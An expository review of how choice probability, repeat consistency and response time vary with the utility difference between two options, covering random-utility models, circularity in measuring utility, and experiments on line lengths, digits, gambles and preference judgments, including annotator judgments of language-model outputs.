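# How choice consistency and response time depend on the utility difference between two options

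## Utility difference, choice probability and consistency

In *Stochastic choice and imperfect judgments of line lengths*, Duffy and Smith (2023) asked 119 people to pick the longer of two lines on a screen. Each person judged a pair measuring 240 and 239 pixels and a pair measuring 240 and 200 pixels, twice each. They chose the longer line 50.84% of the time in the first pair, which is close to chance, and 99.58% of the time in the second. Accuracy rose gradually between these extremes, to 64% for a gap of three pixels, 79% for ten and 95% for twenty. Participants were not rushed and could look back and forth as often as they liked, and they spent more time on the close pairs.

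Both patterns are old findings in psychophysics, the study of how physical quantities relate to what people perceive. They also appear in choices that cannot be checked against a physical measurement, such as choices between gambles. They matter for comparisons of language-model answers too, because developers train models on people's judgments of which answer is better.

In all these cases, the utility difference, written Δ, is how much more a person values one option than the other on a stated scale. For the lines, the scale can be pixels or the money at stake. For gambles, it is usually the output of an estimated utility function. Preference strength is the absolute value of Δ. A near-tie is a comparison in which Δ is small relative to the noise in the person's judgment, so a ten-pixel gap may be a near-tie for one person and an easy choice for someone who judges the lines more precisely.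 The choice curve plots the probability of choosing an option against Δ and is typically S-shaped. The time curve plots mean response time against Δ and usually peaks near Δ = 0.

### The random-utility model

The standard account of the choice curve adds noise to the utility difference. A person picks option A over option B when Δ + ε is above zero, where Δ = u(A) − u(B) and ε is a random error drawn anew for each choice. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, trace this model to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's work of 1927. When A is better, Δ is positive, and the person picks B only if ε is below −Δ. If ε has the same distribution for every pair, that happens less often as Δ grows.

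The exact shape of the curve depends on the distribution of ε. With logistic noise,

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/s)),

where s is the noise scale. This form, the logit model, follows if each option carries its own independent error from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model* gives the variance of one such error as π²/(6μ²), where μ is the inverse of s. The difference between two of them has a logistic distribution with twice that variance, or π²s²/3.

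The main alternative is the probit model, which assumes normal noise and gives P(A) = Φ(Δ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the logistic and normal noise have the same standard deviation, the two models give similar probabilities when Δ is small. At Δ = s, P(A) is 0.73 under logistic noise and 0.71 under normal noise. The predicted error rates differ by a larger factor on easy pairs. At Δ = 6s, the person chooses the worse option about once in 400 tries under logistic noise and about once in 2,100 under normal noise.

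Duffy and Smith compared the two noise distributions on their line data, using 18 versions of the model and a score that penalises extra parameters. Logistic noise fitted better in 17 of them. When they simulated data with a known noise distribution, the method identified it in 92 to 97 runs out of 100. But the logistic model's lead, which was 40 to 50 points in the simplest versions, shrank to six points or fewer once each person had their own sensitivity and their own bias towards the left or right line. Some of the apparent excess of mistakes on easy pairs may therefore come from pooling careful people with careless ones.

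Whatever distribution the noise is assumed to have, choices reveal only the ratio Δ/s. Doubling both the utility differences and the scale of the noise leaves every choice probability unchanged. Bierlaire's *Note on the scale parameter* makes this point for the logit model and adds that a parameter may exist even if the data cannot identify it. The textbook chapter *Discrete Choice and Limited Dependent Variables* explains that analysts fix the variance of the noise by convention, at π²/3 for logit and 1 for probit, which is why coefficients from the two models differ in size even when the curves nearly coincide.

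This makes it hard to compare people. If one annotator prefers answer A 73% of the time and another does so 88% of the time, the second may care twice as much about the difference, or may judge with half the noise. The choices fit both explanations equally well. The model also doesn't explain why judgment is noisy. The drift-diffusion model addresses this by describing how evidence builds up before a choice.

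### Four meanings of "error"

Researchers use the word "error" for at least four different events, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

The least ambiguous error is choosing the objectively smaller quantity, because taste can't explain it. Duffy and Smith paid people according to the length of the line they picked. At the higher of two pay rates, the payment ranged from nothing for 120 pixels to $20 for 320 pixels, so someone who picked a 239-pixel line over a 240-pixel one earned ten cents less if that trial was selected for payment.

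The utility of a gamble can't be measured directly, so a researcher estimates how averse to risk a person is, uses that estimate to compute the utility of each gamble, and counts a choice of the gamble with the lower utility as an error. If the estimate is wrong, a sensible choice can be counted as an error.

Consistency can be measured without estimating utilities, by checking whether people reverse their choices. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues had 103 students choose between the same 37 pairs of lotteries four times each, scattered among other choices, and in 81.21% of cases a student picked the same lottery all four times. A reversal shows that something varied, but not which of the two choices was the mistake. Consistent choices can also be wrong, as when someone asked to pick the longer of two lines always picks the shorter one.

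Disagreement between people differs from inconsistency within one person because it can occur without any noise. If half of a group firmly prefers A and the other half firmly prefers B, the group splits evenly, as it would on a near-tie, even though nobody finds the choice close. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) measures the two separately in its data on how similar people find pairs of language-model responses. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.606 for similarity of form and only 0.329 for similarity of meaning. Yet individual annotators' ratings were highly stable when they rated a pair again after a long delay with its order reversed. These were ratings of similarity, not preferences, but a preference study can draw the same distinction.

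### From choice probability to repeat agreement

Repeat agreement is the share of pairs on which one person makes the same choice on two occasions. The random-utility model ties it directly to the choice curve. Let p be the probability that the person picks A, and suppose that p is the same both times and that the two choices are independent. The person picks A twice with probability p² and B twice with probability (1 − p)². So

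repeat agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

With logistic noise and s = 1, the numbers run as follows.

| Utility difference Δ | Probability of choosing the better option | Repeat agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Repeat agreement is lower than accuracy. Near a tie it rises slowly, with the square of Δ. For example, a person who favours one option 60% of the time repeats a choice only 52% of the time. A person who repeats 80% of choices on pairs of equal difficulty picks the favoured option about 89% of the time. Agreement also falls as the number of repetitions grows. At Δ = 1, two choices match 61% of the time, but four choices all match only 29% of the time, so consistency rates from studies with different numbers of repeats cannot be compared directly.

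The two assumptions can fail in ways that move repeat agreement in opposite directions. Agreement rises if people remember what they chose and stick to it, even with no change in the underlying preference, and falls if their tastes shift between sessions.

When p varies across pairs, average repeat agreement is higher than the formula gives for the average p, by exactly twice the variance of p. For example, if half the pairs have Δ = 0 and half have Δ = 3, the average p is 0.73. The formula gives 0.60 for that average, but the true average repeat agreement is 0.70.

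Repeat agreement differs by the same variance term from inter-annotator agreement, the share of pairs on which two different people make the same choice. On a single pair, two people drawn at random agree at the rate the formula gives for the average p, however much individuals differ. On average, people agree with themselves at a rate that is higher by twice the variance of p across people. If half the annotators choose A 95% of the time and the other half choose it 5% of the time, a typical annotator repeats a choice about 90% of the time and agrees with a random colleague half the time.

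Data from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) allow a rough check of the formula. Practising lawyers compared legal documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. They chose the document intended to be better in 66.9% of comparisons. At that rate, the formula gives an expected agreement of 55.7% between two lawyers, and the measured agreement was 55.3%. The lawyers mostly saw different versions of each document, so part of the apparent noise in their judgments is variation in the documents.

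### When the result is built in

Whether "errors rise near ties" is an empirical claim depends on how Δ was obtained. The utility of a gamble can't be observed, so researchers estimate it from choices, usually with a random-utility model. As Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out, that model already assumes that errors become rarer as the utility difference grows. The economist Gerard Debreu's 1958 definition of utility goes further. Under it, a function u is a utility function if people choose A over B more often than C over D exactly when u(A) − u(B) is larger than u(C) − u(D). A large utility difference then just means that choices are lopsided, so once such a function is found, no further test of the link between utility difference and choice frequency is possible.

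Fitting utility differences to the same choices they are then tested on can make random choices look like preferences. In an extreme case, someone flips a fair coin for every choice, with four choices for each of many pairs. By luck, some pairs split three to one and others two to two. Fitting a separate utility difference to each pair, with s = 1, gives Δ = ln 3, or about 1.1, for a three-to-one split and zero for an even split. Plotted against these fitted values, the same choices fall exactly on the logistic curve, at 0.75 and 0.50, even though the data contain no preferences. Fresh choices on the same pairs would give a flat curve. Studies of gambles typically fit a few numbers per person rather than one per pair, which greatly limits the bias but doesn't change its direction.

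Circularity can also enter, less obviously, through the selection of pairs. In an experiment published in 2017, the economists Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva used a pretest to sort pairs of gambles into "easy" ones, on which most people quickly chose the same option, and "hard" ones, on which choices were slow and nearly even. They concluded that utility differences did little to explain inconsistency. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that the options in easy pairs differed by $15 to $60 in expected value, and those in hard pairs by at most $7.25. Because no pairs fell in between, the easy and hard labels already contained almost all the information in the utility difference, so a regression that included both hid the effect of the utility difference.

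The solution is to measure Δ using something other than the choices being tested. Physical magnitudes, such as line length, are the cleanest source because their scale has units and exists before anyone chooses. But perceived length may not be proportional to length in pixels. Duffy and Smith got a better fit when they assumed that people respond to the logarithm of length, so the analyst still has to choose a scale. Results about line lengths also may not apply to preferences.

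Ratings or bids measure taste more directly. A researcher asks people to rate each item or state the most they would pay for it, and separately asks them to choose between the two. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019) reports such a comparison for written arguments. The argument with the higher individual score was also the majority's choice in 75% of direct comparisons, and in 84.3% of those where the scores differed by more than 0.5. The scores were not fitted to the pairwise choices, so the rise is a real finding, but its size is harder to interpret. Ratings are noisy, so some pairs with equal scores must have differed in quality, which tends to flatten the choice curve. The figures also describe groups, so they mix noise in individual choices with disagreement between people.

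Another option is to create the utility difference deliberately. Yang and colleagues did this expressly to avoid circularity, instructing a model to write documents that were excellent, good or intermediate in depth, precision and four other respects. In a subset of 300 comparisons, lawyers preferred excellent documents to intermediate ones 74.4% of the time and to good ones 64.2% of the time, as expected. But the levels are ordered without having units, and the better document was nearly always longer. When the researchers replaced the weaker documents with new versions that were longer than the excellent ones, the excellent documents were preferred only 42.8% and 45.0% of the time. Much of the difference the lawyers had responded to was therefore length, or something correlated with it.

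For gambles, the usual remedy is to estimate utilities from one set of choices and test them on another. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used 20 lottery pairs to estimate each student's attitude to risk and kept the 37 repeated pairs for the test. The students reversed their choices more often when the estimated utilities were closer, a pattern that random choice would not produce under this procedure. The estimates still depend on an assumed shape for the utility function, and 20 choices give only a rough measure of a person's attitude to risk, so some pairs that look like near-ties in such data were probably easy for the person choosing.

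## How decision time rises as options get closer

Psychologists timed close comparisons long before economists began estimating utilities from choices. In the experiment reported in *The time of perception as a measure of differences in intensity*, James McKeen Cattell (1902) suddenly uncovered two grey squares side by side, and an observer responded with the left or right hand to show which was brighter. Cattell was one of the two observers. Over 100 timings of each comparison, he took an average of 231 milliseconds to tell white from black and 282 to tell white from a grey that reflected half as much light. The other observer averaged 243 and 283.

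Cattell proposed using decision time to measure how different two things seem. He argued that nobody can say with confidence whether two pairs of greys differ by the same amount, but an experimenter can time both comparisons and treat pairs that take equally long as equally different to the mind. V. A. C. Henmon made the same proposal in 1906 after timing judgments of line length. The proposal has the same problem that Debreu's definition of utility raised for choices, because if equal times define equal differences, no experiment can test whether closer options take longer.

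### Lines

Link and Tindall (1971), in *Speed and accuracy in comparative judgments of line length*, extended Henmon's experiment by testing four students who had each already made at least 8,000 similar judgments. A line appeared on a screen for a fifth of a second, another followed, and the student pressed a key for "same" or "different". Half the pairs were identical. The rest differed by one to four millimetres, on lines of at most two centimetres, and the size of the difference stayed fixed within each block of trials. With no deadline, correct answers took 438 milliseconds on average in the four-millimetre blocks and 515 in the one-millimetre blocks, while accuracy fell from 98.8% to 80.4%. When the students had to answer within 460 milliseconds, response time no longer varied with the size of the difference, but accuracy still did.

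Decisions were much slower in Duffy and Smith's two-line experiment. The lines in its 60 pairs differed in length by 1 to 40 pixels, or about half a millimetre to just under two centimetres, and participants made 14,280 choices in all. Only one line was visible at a time, so participants clicked from one side of the screen to the other to compare them. In a straight-line fit, response time fell by 0.129 seconds for each extra pixel of difference, or about five seconds over the full range. The number of clicks also fell by 0.11 per pixel, so participants spent part of the extra time on close pairs looking at the lines again.

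Because line length can be measured, Duffy and Smith could also compare response times for right and wrong answers. With the gap, the line length, the pay rate and each person's average speed held constant, wrong choices took 1.1 seconds longer than right ones, which suggests that mistakes did not come mainly from haste. The difference shrank with practice, starting at about 2.3 seconds and falling by 0.02 seconds per trial, which would bring it to zero near the end of the 120 trials.

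Some of that decline occurred because people sped up as the session went on, and differences in seconds tend to shrink when all the times get shorter. On a logarithmic scale, which captures proportional differences, the extra time on wrong choices fell by roughly three-fifths but did not vanish. The logarithmic analysis is also more trustworthy, because it passed a check that the analysis in seconds failed. Duffy and Smith tested whether correctness was correlated with the errors of their regressions, as it might be if some pairs were harder, or some people slower and less accurate, than the analysis allowed for.

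Errors are not always slower than correct answers. Link and Tindall's students made slower errors on the two hardest levels when they had no deadline, but under the 460-millisecond deadline their errors were at least as fast as their correct answers. In *The random thickness of indifference* (Duffy and Smith, 2024), people could declare themselves indifferent between two lines, and those responses took even longer than wrong choices.

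### Weber's law

Duffy and Smith paired lines of 160, 240 and 320 pixels with slightly shorter ones. When the gap was ten pixels, accuracy fell as the lines got longer, from 89.5% at 160 pixels to 79.4% at 240 and 78.2% at 320. When the gap was a fixed share of the longer line, accuracy hardly changed with line length.

| Longer line | Gap of 10 pixels | Gap of 1/16 of the longer line | Gap of 1/8 of the longer line |
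|---|---|---|---|
| 160 pixels | 89.5% | 89.5% | 98.3% |
| 240 pixels | 79.4% | 91.6% | 99.2% |
| 320 pixels | 78.2% | 90.8% | 97.1% |

Each percentage comes from 238 choices, so the small differences within the last two columns are no larger than chance would produce. The overall pattern is known as Weber's law, after the German scientist Ernst Weber. The smallest difference that people can reliably detect grows in proportion to the size of the things they are comparing. Difficulty therefore depends on the ratio between two magnitudes as well as on the difference. In *The Number Sense*, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene (1997) gives the example of someone who can tell 13 dots from 10 with 90% accuracy. That person will need 26 dots to do equally well against 20. Equal ratios are equal distances on a logarithmic scale, which helps explain why Duffy and Smith's choice model fitted better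 with the logarithm of length.

Response times also depend on the size of the difference relative to the magnitudes being compared. Cattell timed judgments of four pairs of greys, with the two greys in each pair separated by a quarter of the physical range from black to white. He took 239 milliseconds on the darkest pair and 311 on the brightest, and the other observer took 263 and 317. But Cattell did not think that errors were exactly a constant fraction of the magnitude, as Weber's law requires. When he and eight others sorted about 200 grey cards by brightness, their typical error was a seventh of the brightness for the darkest cards and a sixteenth for the lightest. He proposed that errors grow with the square root of the magnitude.

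### Digits

People see line lengths imprecisely, so we would expect them to take longer to compare close ones. A similar delay for digits is harder to explain, because an educated adult knows for certain that 6 is larger than 5. Moyer and Landauer (1967), in *Time required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality*, considered whether people might retrieve the answer for each pair from memory, compute it, or compare digits as they compare physical sizes. They flashed two digits at a time and asked people to press the key on the side of the larger one. According to Dehaene, people took over 100 milliseconds longer on close pairs such as 5 and 6 than on distant pairs such as 2 and 9, and made errors on the close pairs as often as once in ten tries. If people retrieved a stored answer for each pair, distance should have made no difference.

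Moyer and Landauer (1973), in *Determinants of reaction time for digit inequality judgments*, added that the times fitted an equation which A. T. Welford had proposed for comparisons of physical magnitudes. For a larger number L and a smaller number S, it can take the form

time = a + b · log(L / (L − S)),

where a and b are constants. The fraction depends only on the ratio of the two numbers, because doubling both leaves it unchanged. With natural logarithms, the last term is 0.25 for the pair 2 and 9, 0.69 for 1 and 2, 1.79 for 5 and 6, and 2.20 for 8 and 9. The equation thus predicts that close digits are slow, and also that 8 and 9 take longer than 1 and 2.

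The effects of distance and size are hard to separate with single digits, because two digits that are far apart must include a small one. In *Semantic Congruity Effects in Comparative Judgments of Magnitudes of Digits*, Banks, Fujii and Kayra-Stuart (1976) calculated that the smaller digit averages 4.5 across all pairs that are one apart but 3.5 across pairs that are three apart. The psychologist J. M. Parkman had argued that people count up to the smaller digit, which would make the distance effect a by-product of size. Banks and colleagues replied that some effect of distance remains in Parkman's data after allowing for the smaller digit. In their first experiment, the 13 students whose data were kept took 589 milliseconds to compare digits one apart and 556 milliseconds to compare digits two apart.

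Comparing many numbers with one fixed standard removes most of this confusion. Dehaene, Dupoux and Mehler (1990), in *Is Numerical Comparison Digital?*, showed 35 people the numbers from 11 to 99 and asked whether each was larger or smaller than 55. Average response time fell with the logarithm of a number's distance from 55 (|r| = 0.91). Errors rose from 0.2% for the most distant numbers to 6.8% in the fifties. The written digits also had a small effect. Average time rose by 84 milliseconds from 49 to 50, where the first digit starts to match that of 55, compared with about 13 milliseconds between other consecutive numbers nearby.

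It is less certain whether ratio governs response times for digits as it does for lines. Welford's equation correlated almost as well with the times, at 0.89, but it predicts the reverse of the asymmetry that Dehaene and colleagues found between numbers below and above 55. Garsmeur, Morand and Knops (2026), in *Dissociation of Size and Distance Effect in Numerical Magnitude Comparison*, gave 33 people the same task with both numerals and groups of dots. With dots, people took longer above 55 than below it (815 milliseconds versus 743), as Weber's law implies, but with numerals they took less time above 55 (556 versus 568). One rival account explains the effects of distance and size separately. It holds that neighbouring numbers interfere with each other in memory, as closely related words do, and that people respond more slowly to larger numbers because they meet them less often.

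Practice does not remove the effect of distance. Dehaene trained students at the University of Oregon to say whether 1, 4, 6 and 9 were larger or smaller than 5. After 1,600 trials they answered faster overall, but they still took longer for 4 and 6 than for 1 and 9, and the difference was as large as at the start.

### Preferences

Duffy and Smith list a 1937 study by Dashiell and Mosteller and Nogee's 1951 experiment on measuring utility among the early studies that found slower choices when people were nearly indifferent between the options. For preferences, the measure of how far apart two options are has to come from the people choosing.

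Food-choice experiments get that measure from ratings. Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, tracked people's eyes as they chose between two foods they had rated beforehand. Rangel (2017), in *The Role of Attention in Simple Choice*, plots choice probability and decision time from these data. The probability of choosing the left item rises with its rating advantage, and the average decision time falls as the gap between the two items' ratings widens. The average time stays within about three seconds throughout. Noise in the ratings probably flattens the time curve, as it does the choice curve.

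*Dynamics of choice during estimation of subjective value* (Robles-Sotelo, Roberts and Sanabria, 2011) measured the difference between options by preference rank. In the study, 77 people chose between pictures of 19 body washes in all 171 possible pairs, and response time fell exponentially as the difference in rank grew. Each additional rank of difference removed the same fraction of the remaining slowdown, so the first few ranks had the largest effect. But a difference in rank doesn't measure how much more someone likes one product than another. A person may like the first product far more than the second and barely distinguish the ninth from the tenth, yet both pairs are one rank apart.

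Times also fell as people saw each picture more often. In a second experiment with 112 people, this speedup did not carry over to a new kind of choice. Practice can affect times more than closeness does. In the two-line experiment, people sped up by about 0.064 seconds per trial, or nearly eight seconds from the first trial to the last, while choices with the hardest gaps took five seconds longer than those with the easiest. A near-tie late in a session can therefore be quicker than an easy choice at the start, and anyone who ignores trial order will misinterpret both times.

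### The shape and size of the slowdown

The formulas in these studies differ, but they are hard to tell apart over the range that most experiments cover. In Link and Tindall's data, widening the difference between the lines from one millimetre to two shortened response time by 41 milliseconds, the next millimetre shortened it by 24, and the last by 12. A logarithmic curve that matches the first reduction predicts 24 and 17 for the other two. An exponential curve predicts about 23 and 13. The curves diverge only at the extremes. As the difference grows, an exponential curve levels off at a minimum time, as real response times must, while a logarithmic curve keeps falling. As the difference approaches zero, the logarithmic curve rises without limit.

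All the curved versions imply that a given change in distance changes decision time more near a tie. A straight-line slope, such as the 0.129 seconds per pixel in the two-line experiment, averages over this curve, so it probably understates the effect of a pixel when the lines are almost equal and overstates it when they are far apart.

The size of the slowdown varies much more than its shape. The largest slowdown in the table below comes from *An economist and a psychologist form a line* (Duffy and Smith, 2025), in which 112 people had up to a minute to find the longest of two to six lines. Accuracy was 96% when the second-longest line was 31 pixels shorter than the longest, and 39% when it was one pixel shorter.

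| Experiment | Easier and harder comparison | Average times | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cattell, greys (his own times) | White with black; white with mid-grey | 231 and 282 ms | 22% |
| Link and Tindall, two lines | 4 mm apart; 1 mm apart | 438 and 515 ms | 18% |
| Banks and colleagues, digits | Two apart; one apart | 556 and 589 ms | 6% |
| Duffy and Smith, two to six lines | Nearest rival 31 pixels shorter; 1 pixel shorter | 9.98 and 16.07 s | 61% |

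The percentages do not show which kind of comparison is most sensitive to closeness, because each experimenter chose how hard to make the hard pairs. The digit comparison also covers only differences of one and two, a small part of the possible range. In absolute terms, the slowdown depends heavily on the procedure. Closeness adds tens of milliseconds when people glance once and press a key, but it can add several seconds when they can look again.

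### Reliable averages and noisy single decisions

People take longer on average to choose between options that are nearly tied, and this is one of the most dependable effects in psychology. In *The Cognitive Mechanisms of the SNARC Effect*, a study of how people associate numbers with space, 35 participants compared digits with 5, and all of them were slower on average for digits closer to 5. Responses were 15.4 milliseconds faster for each unit of distance, and the reported test statistic implies that individual slopes typically differed from this figure by only about six milliseconds. Dehaene wrote that in more than ten years of such experiments he had never found anyone who compared 5 and 6 as quickly as 2 and 9.

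The distance between two numbers predicts average decision times much better than the time of a single decision. The correlation of 0.91 that Dehaene and colleagues found means that log distance accounted for 83% of the variation in the average times for each number. Garsmeur and colleagues analysed single trials in nearly the same task. Their test statistics imply that, after removing differences in people's overall speed, the ratio between each number and 55 accounted for only about 3.5% of the variation for numerals and 12% for dots.

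These figures are compatible because averaging reduces noise, so an effect that explains little of the variation between single trials can explain most of the variation between averages. Each average in the 1990 experiment pooled up to 70 or 140 response times, depending on how often the number appeared. If an effect explains 3.5% of the variation between single trials and the rest is independent noise, it explains about 72% of the variation between averages of 70 trials and 84% between averages of 140.

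The same arithmetic makes it risky to compare shares of variation across studies. *Conducting Web-Based Experiments for Numerical Cognition Research* repeated a digit comparison online and found that distance accounted for 13% of the variation within people, compared with 38% in the earlier study it followed. The calculation used each person's typical time at each distance, so the share depends on both the strength of the distance effect and the number of trials used to calculate each typical time.

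Duffy and Smith's regressions allow a similar estimate for slow, paid decisions. Their coefficients and standard errors imply that the difference in length between the two lines explained 3% to 4% of the variation in response time between trials, and 7% to 8% of the variation in log response time, after controlling for each person's average speed, practice, pay and the length of the longer line. If log response times are roughly normally distributed, the same person would take longer on a one-pixel difference than on an 11-pixel difference about 58% of the time. When the comparison is with a 40-pixel difference, which almost everyone judges correctly, that figure rises to a little under 80%.

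A slow answer is therefore weak evidence that a particular pair was close. The person may have been distracted or new to the task, or the pair may have been hard for reasons other than closeness. A slow answer is also weak evidence about whether the choice was right. Across all trials in the two-line experiment, the correlation between response time and choosing the longer line was −0.096. Konovalov and Krajbich tested whether response times can nevertheless help predict which choices people will later reverse.

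## Why equal utility differences can be unequally hard

A logarithmic scale can explain why people find a ten-pixel difference harder to see between long lines than between short ones. But no change of scale can explain the results of an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo published in 1969. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes the experiment, in which inmates of a Michigan prison tried to pick the larger of two rectangles. Two of the rectangles had the same area but different shapes, and the inmates chose each half the time when they appeared together. Another rectangle was slightly larger than both. The inmates correctly chose it 85% of the time over the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67% over the one with a different shape.

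If choices depended only on the utility difference, those two percentages would be the same. An even split between the other two rectangles would mean that they have equal utility, so the largest rectangle's utility would exceed each of theirs by the same amount, whatever the utility scale. The difference in shape made one of the comparisons harder.

### Conflict within an option

Some of the difficulty arises before any comparison. Fischer, Luce and Jia (2000), in *Attribute Conflict and Preference Uncertainty*, had people rate options described by several attributes. People took longer to rate options that were good in some respects and bad in others, and their ratings contained more error. Ratings were faster and contained less error when attribute values were very high or very low. Error here means unreliability. Luce, Jia and Fischer (2003), in *How Much Do You Like it?*, describe the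 earlier work as a study of whether people give the same rating twice. They replicated the effect of conflict and also measured doubt by having people put a confidence interval around each rating.

Fischer and colleagues account for these results with a model in which the importance of each attribute varies randomly. Suppose someone scores flats out of ten for price and for location, and gives price a weight w and location a weight 1 − w. The weight averages 0.5 but varies from one occasion to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A flat that scores 5 on both is worth 5 whatever the weight. A flat that scores 9 for price and 1 for location is worth 1 + 8w, which also averages 5 but has a standard deviation of 0.8. The curve that converts an attribute's level into value can vary too. If its two ends are fixed, a change in its curvature affects the values of intermediate levels most,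 which would explain why extreme levels are easier to rate.

Across items, longer judgment times were strongly correlated with more error. Across participants, however, Fischer and colleagues found a tradeoff between effort and accuracy, in which people who took longer rated more reliably. A slow rating can therefore come from either a hard item or a careful person.

An option that is hard to rate can still be easy to choose. The flat that scores 9 and 1 is better by exactly one point than a flat that scores 8 and 0, whatever the weight on price, because a shift in the weights changes both values equally. If the second flat instead scores 0 and 8, it is still worth 4 on average and its attributes conflict just as much, but the difference between the flats becomes 16w − 7, where w is the weight on price. This difference averages one point, with a standard deviation of 1.6. If the weight follows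 a normal distribution, the person picks the flat that is worse on average about 27% of the time.

Conflict can also slow choices between groups of items. In *Information sources and congruency modulate preference-based decision making processes*, people chose between two groups of food items. They were slower and less accurate when each group contained more items, and performed worse when one item in a group was inconsistent with the others.

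### Tradeoffs between options

Soltani, De Martino and Camerer (2012), whose results He and Natenzon summarise, used gambles to separate utility difference from difficulty, much as the rectangles do. For each of 21 students, the experimenters adjusted a safer and a riskier lottery until the student chose each about half the time. They then introduced a lottery that was plainly better than the safer one. Students chose it 95% of the time over the safer lottery but only 78% of the time over the riskier one, although its utility advantage over the two should have been the same. When the new lottery was plainly worse than the safer one, students chose the safer lottery over it 96% of the time and the riskier lottery over it 67% of the time.

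When one option is at least as good as another in every respect and better in some, it dominates the other, and nobody has to weigh a gain against a loss. He and Natenzon study a class of models, which Halff proposed in 1976, that allows for this difference:

P(A) = F((u(A) − u(B)) / d(A, B)),

where F is an increasing S-shaped function and d measures how different the two options are. The function d has to behave like a physical distance, so a direct route is never longer than a detour through another option. In the probit version, d is the standard deviation of the noise in the comparison. The noise scale, which the basic random-utility model holds fixed, now varies from pair to pair. It is smaller for similar options because they share much of their noise, which cancels. A pair with a large utility difference can thus be a near-tie if the options are different enough.

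He and Natenzon prove that a model that lets d vary freely has one testable implication. If people choose A over B 60% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, the model requires them to choose A over C more than 60% of the time. Models based on the difference alone require more than 80%. Choices between the rectangles and between the lotteries violate the stricter rule but satisfy the looser one. So do the mating choices of female túngara frogs. The frogs preferred one male call to a second 63% of the time, the second to a third 84% of the time, and the first to the third 69% of the time.

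Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, give d a specific form for options with several attributes. They convert each attribute difference into utility and add the absolute values. The utility difference is the same sum with the signs kept. Dividing the utility difference by d gives a ratio whose absolute value runs from 0, when advantages and disadvantages cancel exactly, to 1, when one option dominates.

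The table extends one of their examples, in which all three attributes count equally. Each row compares an option with the same alternative, which scores 3, 15 and 5. The utility difference is 3 in every row. The last column uses the choice curve from their simulations, P = 1 − ½√(1 − r), where r is the ratio.

| Option | Attribute differences | Sum of their sizes | Ratio | Probability of choosing the better option |
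|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 7, 9 | +7, −8, +4 | 19 | 0.16 | 54% |
| 3, 14, 9 | 0, −1, +4 | 5 | 0.60 | 68% |
| 4, 16, 6 | +1, +1, +1 | 3 | 1.00 | 100% |

Shubatt and Yang measure the dissimilarity of two lotteries by the area between their cumulative payoff distributions. A sure $9 and a lottery that pays $27 with a 25% chance and $3 otherwise have the same expected value, which is $2.44 more than that of a lottery that pays $20 with a 20% chance and $3.20 otherwise. For someone who cares only about expected value, the ratio of utility difference to dissimilarity in a comparison with the $20 lottery is 0.36 for the sure $9 and 0.89 for the $27 lottery, whose payoffs follow a similar pattern.

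Shubatt and Yang's most direct test used phone plans with two to four kinds of fee. Participants chose for an imaginary customer whose data use they knew, and could earn a bonus based on the money they saved. Shubatt and Yang therefore knew the exact value difference in every pair without estimating anyone's tastes. When the same problem came up twice, people switched plans about 5% of the time if one plan nearly dominated the other, and more than four times as often at the lowest ratios. Errors, response times and self-reported doubt also rose as the ratio fell. Holding the value difference constant did not change any of these four relationships.

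The participants were told how much each fee mattered, so these choices were hard mostly because of the adding up. When a choice depends on taste, people may also be unsure how much weight to give each attribute. Shubatt and Yang found the same pattern in choices between delayed payments and in choices between lotteries, where reversals rose from 16% at the highest ratios to nearly 30% at the lowest. In both cases they had to estimate the utilities from people's choices, which makes it harder to be sure that low-ratio pairs were not simply closer in value. But the lottery results were similar when they assumed that people care only about expected value, which let them calculate the ratio without estimating anyone's attitude to risk.

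The ratio misses some kinds of difficulty. It always equals 1 when two options differ in only one attribute, so it implies that people can judge a one-pixel difference between two lines as easily as a 40-pixel one, contrary to what Duffy and Smith found. Shubatt and Yang acknowledge that their measure ignores how easy it is to notice dominance. The measure suits attributes that people can read off exactly, such as prices. When people perceive attributes imprecisely, a model also needs noise in each attribute.

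### Overall value

Two pairs of options can have the same utility difference even when both options in one pair are better than both in the other. If people perceived value the way they perceive line length, a fixed difference would be harder to detect between better options, just as it is between longer lines. Economists often assume something similar when they say that an extra dollar matters less to a richer person.

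By contrast, Shevlin, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *High-value decisions are fast and accurate, inconsistent with diminishing value sensitivity*, found that people chose faster between high-value options than between middling ones when the value difference was held constant. This was true in three separate studies, in which 44 people chose between snack foods they had rated, 50 between abstract images they had rated, and 70 between arrays of coloured squares whose point values they had learned. Each person made 270 choices, and both options always came from the same third of the value range. Accuracy also rose with overall value, although the trend was not statistically significant for snacks. The coloured squares provide the strongest evidence because Shevlin and colleagues could give the low, middle and high sets identical value differences instead of relying on ratings.

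Later work supports the result on speed better than the result on accuracy. Pirrone, Sala and Evans (2025), in *High-value decisions are made quickly, with no consistent effect on accuracy*, reanalysed 40 datasets, including those from the three studies above. When the total value of a pair was one standard deviation higher, responses were about 3% faster on average, and 4% to 5% faster in preference-based choices. The effect on speed was close to zero when the options were numbers or gambles described by numbers. Accuracy fell as overall brightness rose when people judged which of two stimuli was brighter, but showed no consistent trend in the other kinds of choice.

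Pirrone and colleagues found that people chose faster between equal options when both were worth more. A better utility scale can't explain this, because the utility difference between equal options is zero on every scale. It could explain faster choices between unequal high-value options if ratings understate the differences between things people like a lot. Two foods with the same rating may not be equally good, but the effect also appeared in every dataset that included equal pairs and used abstract stimuli with learned values.

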